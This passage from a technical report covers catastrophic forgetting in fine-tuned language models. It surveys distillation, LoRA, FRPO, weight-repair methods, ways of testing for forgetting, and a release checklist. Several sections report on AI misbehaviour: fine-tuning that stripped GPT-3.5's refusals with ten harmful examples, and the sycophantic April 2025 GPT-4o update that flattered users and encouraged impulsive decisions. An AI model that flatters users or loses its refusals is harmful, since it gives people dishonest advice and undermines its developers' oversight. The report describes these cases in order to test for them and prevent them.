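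The gradients explain the difference. Let $p_a$ and $q_a$ be the probabilities that the student and teacher give to token $a$, and let $z_a$ be the student's raw score for it before the model converts scores into probabilities. Then

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p)}{\partial z_a}=p_a-q_a,\qquad \frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|q)}{\partial z_a}=p_a\Big[\ln\frac{p_a}{q_a}-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\|q)\Big]$$

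Reverse KL multiplies the correction by the student's own probability, so it barely teaches a name to which the student gives almost no probability. For example, if the student gives Marchetti 0.001 and Okafor 0.999, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, forward KL pushes Marchetti's score up with a strength of 0.899 and reverse KL with a strength of 0.009. If the student instead gives Marchetti a probability of one in a million, the forward push is still 0.9, but the reverse push is only 0.000016. On-policy RL has much the same problem with unknown facts.

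*Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) varied the KL direction, the source of the practice answers and the speed at which the teacher follows the student. Across 1,200 runs with two models, this speed affected learning most. Learning improved as the teacher followed more quickly, up to a point that depended on the task, then declined. The models learned slightly more with forward KL, but one of them also forgot more.

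Two of the tasks contradicted what the models already knew, for instance by using base-nine arithmetic. On these, the student learned much more when the teacher wrote the answers than when it wrote them itself, with almost no extra forgetting. A change of chief executive also contradicts old knowledge, so teacher-written answers are worth trying for Halden, although Zuin and colleagues tested rules rather than facts. SFT still produced the most learning on most tasks, but it caused more forgetting for the same gain than most self-distillation settings did.

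### Restoring an assistant that has learned new documents

Distillation can also follow an ordinary update and undo its side effects. In October 2025, Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* described building an assistant that knew the company's internal documents. The starting model, Qwen3-8B, followed instructions well but had never seen the documents. The table shows the model's accuracy on questions about the documents and its score on IFEval, the test of instruction following.

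| Model | Internal documents | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distillation from Qwen3-8B | 41% | 83% |

Training on the documents alone raised the knowledge score by 25 points and lowered the instruction-following score by 40. Thinking Machines then replaced 30% of the data with chat, using prompts from a public collection and answers written by Qwen3-8B itself. This form of replay reduced the loss in instruction following to 6 points, but it also reduced the gain in knowledge to 18. No mixture fully preserved instruction following, not even one made up entirely of chat. Answers from Qwen3-8B preserved it better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B.

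Training on saved answers failed here much as it did in Chen's Self-SFT runs. Thinking Machines suggests that each batch moves the model slightly because it is a finite sample, and these errors build up.

The last stage avoids this by sampling new answers throughout. The updated model answered the chat prompts, and the original Qwen3-8B served as the teacher. Each token $y_t$ in an answer received the advantage

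$$A_t=\ln\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\ln\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. If the updated model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the original gives it 0.05, the advantage is −2.3, and training makes that token less likely. This restored 4 of the 6 lost points. Knowledge also rose by 5 points, although this stage used no documents. The model had probably stored more than it could express, and better instruction following helped it answer. The final model had 23 of the 25 points of knowledge gained by training on documents alone, at a cost of 2 points of instruction following instead of 40.

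Using the original model as the teacher didn't erase the new knowledge, even though that model contained little information about the documents, most likely because the chat prompts were unrelated to them. Prompts about Halden's management would have trained the new model to answer "Okafor" again. A trainer using this repair should keep the updated subjects out of the prompts.

Distillation in this form takes little compute because the teacher model only has to process each answer once. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen team, in which on-policy distillation brought a model to 74.4% on a mathematics competition in 1,800 GPU-hours, while RL reached 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours. The company proposes keeping an assistant current by alternating between training on new documents and distilling from the earlier model, but it reports only one such cycle. In Shenfeld's tests (third row of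 the earlier table), the same distillation step recovered between 45% and 81% of what SFT had lost and left new-task accuracy almost unchanged.

Large developers now train separate specialists, for example in mathematics, programming and tool use, and then use them all as teachers for a single student, which learns on its own answers. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialists. The infrastructure vendor VESSL AI lists DeepSeek V4 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash as trained in similar ways. A developer could update one skill by retraining its specialist and repeating the distillation. VESSL AI reports that DeepSeek V4 used reverse KL, which suits skills better than facts according to Tang and Yang's results.

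### Restricting what may change

A KL penalty protects a model only on the text where the trainer measures it. This is probably why Marek's penalty, measured on text resembling pre-training data, did much more to limit forgetting than InstructGPT's, measured on customer requests. In tests by Kaplan and colleagues, final accuracy on known facts was 91% with a penalty on outputs and 78% to 84% with limits on the weights.

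Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the updated model uses $W+BA$, where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ only a few rows. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, a rank-16 addition has about 131,000 trainable parameters instead of 16.8 million. This saves memory, and the owner can remove the addition at any time.

LoRA has a reputation for learning less and forgetting less than full fine-tuning, but recent evidence that it forgets less is mixed. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, compared the two methods on seven tasks and found that LoRA avoided 86% of the damage to other abilities while reaching 95% of full fine-tuning's accuracy on the new tasks. But Thinking Machines found that a LoRA version learned less from the documents and still lost instruction following, and in Marek's test with mathematical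 text, LoRA learned less and forgot more. When Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B to classify legal text, the model's score on a general mathematics test fell from 39.3% to 3.6%, so adjusting a small number of weights can evidently still change a model's behaviour a great deal.

Sparse memory finetuning updates only the weights most closely tied to the new material. It needs a model with memory layers, which hold a large table of entries and look up only a few for each input. The trainer changes only the entries that the model looks up unusually often for the new text compared with ordinary text. In principle, the entries for Halden can then change while those for algebra stay fixed.

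*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) found that sparse memory finetuning balanced learning and forgetting better than LoRA or full fine-tuning on factual questions. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) applied the method to existing models by adding memory layers after pre-training. It found little forgetting, while full fine-tuning taught the models little and badly damaged their performance on school mathematics. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) got less favourable results in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, when they trained a model with half a billion parameters on medical exam questions. Sparse memory raised its score by only 2.5 points and kept two measures of forgetting within about a point of the original model's results. LoRA and full fine-tuning gained more but forgot more. The method is well suited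 to learning facts but still needs tests on larger models.

### Preparing a model for later fine-tuning

All these measures depend on the person doing the update. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, instead change the RL stage before release so that later fine-tuning does less damage. Ordinary RL maximises the average reward of the model itself. Their method, FRPO, considers every model within a certain KL divergence of it, since later fine-tuning could lead to any of them, and maximises the lowest average reward among these. The mathematics reduces to maximising

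$$-\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[e^{-r(x,y)/\lambda}\big]$$

with the usual KL penalty. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the more a few bad answers count. Suppose one model always earns a reward of 0.8, while another earns 1 in 85% of its answers and 0 in the rest. The second has the higher average, 0.85, but with $\lambda$ at 0.2 its FRPO score is only 0.37, against 0.8 for the first. FRPO favours the consistent model because fine-tuning can easily make its rival's occasional failures more common.

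Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO and with FRPO, and both versions reached 73% accuracy. They then fine-tuned each on programming. The GRPO model's mathematics score fell to 42.3% and the FRPO model's to 64.5%, while their programming scores were almost the same. FRPO models trained to refuse harmful requests also kept more of that behaviour after fine-tuning on general instructions or school mathematics. FRPO needs no more computation than GRPO, but it has to be used during the RL stage, so a firm updating a finished model cannot apply it. It also doesn't prevent forgetting entirely, since the FRPO model's mathematics score still fell by 8.5 points.

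### Repairing the weights after training

If a model has already forgotten something and the developer still has the original weights, the simplest repair is to average the two versions:

$$W^{*}=(1-\alpha)\,W_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,W_{\text{new}}$$

This shrinks every change made by fine-tuning by the same proportion, whether it was useful or harmful. Abro and Tahir try to separate the two with a method called DG-Hard. They treat the change in each weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. They argue that a few strong patterns encode the new task, while the many weak ones are mostly noise from training in small batches. DG-Hard deletes the patterns below a cut-off, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median strength. The repair needs no data or training and takes minutes on one GPU for models of 3 to 4 billion parameters.

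The repairs were tested on two models, each fine-tuned on seven tasks. Fine-tuning often severely damaged one ability. For example, a Qwen model trained on medical questions fell from 93.0% to 1.1% on school mathematics. Fine-tuning also raised some scores on tests the model hadn't been trained for, and the table shows how much of these gains each repair kept. FAPM, the third method, undoes most of the individual weight changes, using a score for likely forgetting to choose which ones.

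| Repair | Lost ability recovered | Side benefits kept | New-task accuracy, relative to the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DG-Hard | 80.9% | 73.1% | 97.3% |
| Averaging | 76.3% | 55.8% | 97.5% |
| FAPM | 86.9% | −6.2% | 77.8% |

The last column compares total accuracy, so it understates how much new learning is lost. If fine-tuning raised a score from 60% to 80%, keeping 97.3% of the final accuracy would leave 77.8%, or 89% of the 20-point gain. DG-Hard was usually better than averaging on the Qwen model and usually worse on the Llama model. It also restored some of the refusals lost in fine-tuning. One Llama model refused 88% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 75.5% after it and 84% after the repair.

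None of the seven tasks involved updating a model with recent facts. Abro and Tahir warn that DG-Hard deletes useful changes when they are spread over many weak patterns, and thousands of unrelated facts might well be stored that way. A developer who repairs a factual update by either method should then retest the new facts.

### Repair without changing the weights

Tang and colleagues' HyperRepair leaves the fine-tuned model intact and attaches a small network that corrects the model's internal state just before it chooses each token. Based on the prompt, a gate turns the correction on for general questions and off for questions in the model's specialty. A second network, trained on nine repaired models, produces corrections for new models so that each one doesn't have to be trained separately. This second network needs only a measure of how the new model's internal states differ from the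 original model's on 150 general prompts. The correction adds about 0.13% to the number of parameters and runs at every token.

On six models from fields it had not been trained on, HyperRepair raised the average score on 15 general tests to 93.4% of the original models' average, from about 82% before the repair, based on the scores in the paper. The repaired models also kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' score in their own fields. Recovery was uneven. The Qwen model trained on legal text recovered fully in mathematics, but its score on one programming test, originally 56.1%, rose only from 22.0% to 34.8%. On some multiple-choice tests the repaired models beat the originals, probably because the correction was trained on labelled examples of general tasks. These gains raise the average and partly hide the remaining losses on other tests. The method makes most sense for a company with many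 adapted versions of one model, since the company has to train the first nine repairs itself.

*SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no further training. The fine-tuned model answers the question first. The original model then receives the question and that answer, with an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply. Across 19 pairs of models, this kept 92.0% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94.2% of the losses. On a mathematics competition, the original models averaged 11.3%, the fine-tuned models 56.0% and the combination 53.8%. On instruction following, the scores were 71.3%, 52.7% and 69.8%, respectively.

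The combination can also answer questions that neither model can answer alone, such as a hard problem with strict formatting rules. It works through text only, so the second model can be closed. However, it requires running two models for every question. It could also fail on changed facts, which the tests didn't cover. An original model that is confident about Okafor might treat "Marchetti" as a concrete error and correct it. A developer using this method for a factual update should tell the original model that the other has more recent information.

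### Which measure suits which situation

| Situation | Measure | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adding facts to a model whose pre-training data is unavailable | Replay of text the model writes itself, with a KL term | Extra computation; small, heavily trained models may have no room |
| Adding facts from articles with worked answers | SDFT with forward KL | About twice the computation of SFT or more; weak below about 7 billion parameters |
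| An assistant has learned new documents but follows instructions less well | Distillation from its earlier version on general prompts | Prompts must avoid the updated subjects |
| Combining several separately trained skills | Distillation from several teachers | Each teacher needs its own training |
| An update that the owner may want to remove | LoRA | Often learns less and may still forget |
| Frequent small additions of facts | Sparse memory | Needs memory layers; modest gains in one test |
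| Releasing a model that others will fine-tune | FRPO | Works only during the RL stage |
| A damaged model, with the old weights but no training data | DG-Hard or averaging | Gives up some new learning; untested on new facts |
| Many adapted versions of one model | HyperRepair | Needs a set of repaired models first; programming recovers only partly |
| A damaged model whose weights can't be changed | Its answer as context for the original model | Two models per question; the original may reject new facts |

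## Testing an updated model for lost abilities before release

Developers usually decide whether an updated model is fit to replace the old one by comparing average test scores from before and after training. These averages can stay the same even when many individual answers change.

### Counting answers one by one

Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 questions before and after an update and gets 700 right each time. Its average score would be the same even if 80 answers went from right to wrong and another 80 from wrong to right, leaving only 620 that stayed correct. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon and colleagues argue that averages are a poor measure of knowledge because facts aren't interchangeable. Remembering one American president, for example, doesn't make up for forgetting another. The researchers therefore compare a model's answers before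 and after an update question by question, and count losses and gains separately.

These counts also show how precisely the test can measure the net change. If $L$ answers were lost and $G$ gained, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{L+G}$. Here that is $\sqrt{160}$, or about 13 questions (1.3 percentage points). A developer who will accept a drop of no more than one point needs a larger test.

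Guessing creates false losses. A model that knew nothing and guessed at random both times would appear to lose 19% of four-option questions and gain another 19%. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of losses due to chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_0}{k-1}\,(1-a_1)$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the accuracies before and after the update and $k$ is the number of options. The first factor is the share of lucky guesses before the update. With four options, a guessing model is wrong three times for every time it is right, so 300 wrong answers imply about 100 lucky ones. Multiplying this 10% by the later error rate of 30% gives 3%, or 30 questions. Subtracting them leaves 50 real losses, and the same calculation in reverse leaves 50 real gains.

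The formula assumes that a question the model guessed on before the update is no more likely than any other to be answered wrongly afterwards. That is doubtful, because a model usually has to guess on the same questions again. In the example, it can answer 600 questions and guesses on the other 400. If it guesses on those same 400 after the update, 75 of its 100 lucky answers will become wrong by chance. Only 5 of the 80 losses would then be real, whereas the formula gives 50.

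Repeated runs help to settle which figure is nearer the truth. A developer can run the old model twice and count how many answers change, which gives a baseline for an update that did nothing. It can also count a loss only if the old model was right in two runs and the new one wrong in two. If both models guessed at random on 400 four-option questions, this would cut the expected number of false losses from 75 to 14. Harmon and colleagues tried a version of this with three runs per model, and the results closely matched those from their formula on which abilities had suffered most. Shuffling the order of the options between runs can also help, since a model that doesn't know the answer may pick the same letter every time.

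### Losses by type of training

Harmon and colleagues applied the corrected counts to nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 sub-tests. Each pair consisted of a released model and the model it came from. The table shows some of the results as percentages of questions.

| Training | Model | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| Continued pre-training on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
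| Turning a base model into an assistant | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Turning a base model into an assistant | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 6.0 | 10.0 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning, broad dataset | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning, code only | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |
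| Reasoning, mathematics only | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |

The separate counts matter because an average can hide losses. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average barely changed, yet the model lost about one answer in nine. Most of the gains from training base models were in mathematics and logic, and probably came partly from making existing knowledge easier to access with a plain question.

Assistants lost the most in two groups of tests that the researchers call culture and knowledge. Qwen2.5 14B lost 23.4% of its knowledge answers and gained 5.1%. But the knowledge group includes counting objects and reading children's stories, and the culture group has only two tests, one on sport and one on film recommendations. The losses may therefore reflect changes in how the models handle a few kinds of question.

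These released models showed no consistent difference between SFT and RL, which seems to conflict with the controlled experiments of 2025. The closest comparison is between the two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models trained from the same Qwen base. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen by SFT, and the Qwen team made QwQ mainly by RL. Their losses differ by less than a point, but their training data also differed. Another RL model, Intellect-2, lost only 1.3% of its answers but gained only 1.4%, so it had hardly changed. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the training methods themselves.

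Harmon and colleagues think the breadth of the training data matters more than the method, because models trained only on mathematics or code lost the most. A more controlled experiment by Thede and colleagues casts some doubt on this. They replaced their half-legal, half-general training data with entirely general data, keeping the models and settings the same, and some abilities suffered less while others suffered more. Some general data may still be better than none, but adding more doesn't reliably protect every ability.

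### Testing behaviour as well as knowledge

CapTrack, the set of tests that Thede and colleagues used to compare SFT with DPO, divides its benchmarks into three groups.

| Group | What it covers | Examples of tests |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Knowledge, reasoning, use of supplied text, keeping to the evidence, coping with rewording and other languages | Exam questions, programming, reworded mathematics problems |
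| What it does by default | Willingness to answer, completeness, length, hedging and layout | Unsafe requests, requests with missing information, open-ended questions |
| How it carries out instructions | Constraints, output formats, tools, several turns of conversation, long documents and citations | Answers in a fixed data format, choosing a software tool, naming the source of a claim |

A short list of tests can miss lost abilities. After training on legal data, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.4% higher on a hard knowledge test and 0.7% higher on instruction following. A developer who ran only those two tests would have approved the model, even though its performance in other languages had fallen by 16.4%.

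Much of the damage from SFT was in behaviour. Llama models became 16.6% worse at keeping track of a conversation over several turns, and Gemma models 10.2% worse. The Gemma models' tendency to attempt requests that lacked necessary information fell by 54.9%. That change could improve a legal assistant but make a general one annoying to use, so a developer has to decide in advance which changes count as harm. The Llama models' answers became 14.1% less complete after SFT, but after a further DPO stage they were 4.8% more complete than the original models' answers.

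Model size had its clearest effect on citations, where smaller models lost more accuracy in naming the right source. SFT on medical data sometimes failed to improve even medical answers. A judge model preferred the SFT models' answers to medical questions over the original models' in only 9% to 42% of comparisons. For the DPO models the range was 69% to 89%, though those models had been trained on preferences of this kind.

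An automated judge, GPT-4o mini, scored 14 of CapTrack's 52 measures. Using other judges typically shifted the measured changes by about one percentage point, so the large effects don't depend on the choice of judge. The relative scores need more careful interpretation, because a fall from 4% to 2% counts the same as one from 80% to 40%. CapTrack also compares average scores within each benchmark, so a developer who uses it still needs to count individual losses.

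### Lost facts and unexpressed facts

Harmon and colleagues point out that their counts don't distinguish facts an update has erased from facts the model still stores but no longer produces.

The quickest way to check whether a lower score reflects a lost ability is to read some of the answers marked wrong. Several models trained on code put the right answer inside a short program, where the scoring software couldn't find it. Others gave a number when the question asked for the letter beside it. When another language model scored the answers instead, the apparent losses of the worst outlier, a mathematics model, shrank, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

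Changing the prompt can reveal abilities that seemed lost. Code models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when researchers asked them questions in a chat format with no examples. Adding a few worked examples that showed only how to lay out an answer removed much of the apparent loss. A developer can also reword the question or ask the model to reason first. If a small change like this brings an answer back, the fact was still in the weights.

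Multiple-choice questions test whether a model recognises an answer that it doesn't produce. Suppose an updated model is asked to name 200 former chief executives and gets 40% right, but picks the right name from four options 85% of the time. Random guessing among four options gives about one right answer for every three wrong ones, so the 15% of wrong choices imply about 5% of lucky ones. The model therefore recognises roughly 80% of the names, twice as many as it can produce. Testers should give the original model both tests too, because models often recognise more than they can recall even before an update. The wrong options should come from the same industry as the right one. If the question asks who ran Halden, a freight company, and Okafor is the only name associated with freight, the model could pick it without remembering that she ran Halden.

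Brief retraining is the most demanding check. The developer retrains a copy of the updated model for a few steps on half of the missing facts, then tests it on the other half. If the copy can now recall the second half, those facts must have been in the weights, since the retraining data didn't contain them. Testing the copy on similar facts that the original model never knew shows how much of the improvement is just better guessing. If the missing facts don't return, they may have been erased, but a different prompt or kind of retraining might still recover them.

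HyperRepair restores abilities without changing the fine-tuned weights, which is indirect evidence that fine-tuned models keep much of what they appear to lose. But Tang and colleagues trained the added network on general questions with answers, so the network may have supplied some of the missing ability itself.

### Safety after harmless training

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests. They removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets also weakened safety, though to a lesser extent.

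Sabbaghi and colleagues measured the effect on newer models in 2026. They used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and a Mistral model to respond safely. They then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, with and without LoRA, at learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $6\times10^{-5}$, for one or two passes through the data. The further a model moved from its starting point, the lower its scores for both safety and helpfulness, though larger models lost less. Helpfulness dropped in every model at a KL divergence of around 0.3 per token, or about 60 over a 200-token answer.

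Training on school mathematics doesn't always harm safety, as Cao and colleagues' bank-robbery example showed. The strength of the training probably matters as well as its subject, so a developer can't assume that refusals have survived because the data was harmless. Refusals can also weaken when the average drop is small, as they did in the Llama models after DPO.

A safety test also needs enough prompts to detect rare failures. CapTrack uses 200 unsafe requests. A model that fails on 1.5% of such requests would still refuse all 200 about one time in twenty, so a perfect score doesn't rule out that failure rate. Over a million unsafe requests, that rate would produce about 15,000 failures. The test should also include harmless requests that resemble unsafe ones, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

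### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An updated model can pass its tests and keep all its knowledge but still be unfit for release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that was markedly sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please people at the expense of honest or sensible advice. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the problem in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

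OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more use of feedback from users. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. The update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. People sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them, so this reward can favour agreeable replies. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It didn't publish an experiment that separated the causes.

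The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts. Users also seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users'. This was unsurprising, because the A/B tests measured much the same approval that the new reward had encouraged. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It gave more weight to the favourable numbers and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

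By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the worst of it, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let some users volunteer to try new versions early. It also promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It had considered the update too subtle to announce in advance, but said it would announce even subtle updates in future.

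Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that the model had forgotten facts. Question-by-question counts on a knowledge test would probably have missed its sycophancy, which CapTrack doesn't measure either. Testers can easily check for sycophancy directly by asking a question neutrally, asking it again after the user has stated a wrong opinion, and counting how often the answer changes to match. Updated facts need this check too, because a model that has only just learned about Marchetti may give in when a user insists that Okafor still runs Halden.

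### A release checklist

1. Set the standards before training. Choose the tests, decide how much loss is acceptable on each and record the old model's answers over several runs. A few tests may be enough to choose between training settings, as Joshi and colleagues found, but the release decision needs the full set, including questions that played no part in that choice.

2. Ask for each new fact in several forms. For Halden, these should include a direct question, a reworded one, the reverse ("Which company does Marchetti run?") and one that depends on the fact, such as who would sign a contract for the company. Sample several answers to each, because an old belief can resurface in some of them after the model has learned the new one.

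3. Test the old facts nearest to the new ones. The model should still know that Okafor once ran Halden and who runs similar companies, since interference is most likely there. Include appointments made after the new data ends, where the right response is to search or to admit ignorance.

4. Test general abilities with written answers as well as multiple choice. Cover mathematics, programming, instruction following, long conversations and every language that users rely on. Count losses and gains separately, and give each important ability its own limit so that a gain in one can't hide a loss in another.

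5. Test safety and conduct. Use unsafe requests, harmless ones that resemble them, unanswerable questions and users who are confidently wrong. Have people hold long conversations with the model, and give someone the authority to stop the release on their advice.

6. Release the update to a small share of users first and keep a way back. This means saving the old weights together with the system prompt and software that ran with them, and practising the switch beforehand. A firm that tunes a hosted model should check how long the provider will keep the old version available. Averaging the old and new weights is a less dependable fallback. Harmon and colleagues found that it worked tolerably when training had changed the weights by less than 2% of their overall size, but produced broken models at 20% and above. Restoring the old model also removes the new facts, so the developer should have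 the most important ones ready to add to the system prompt.
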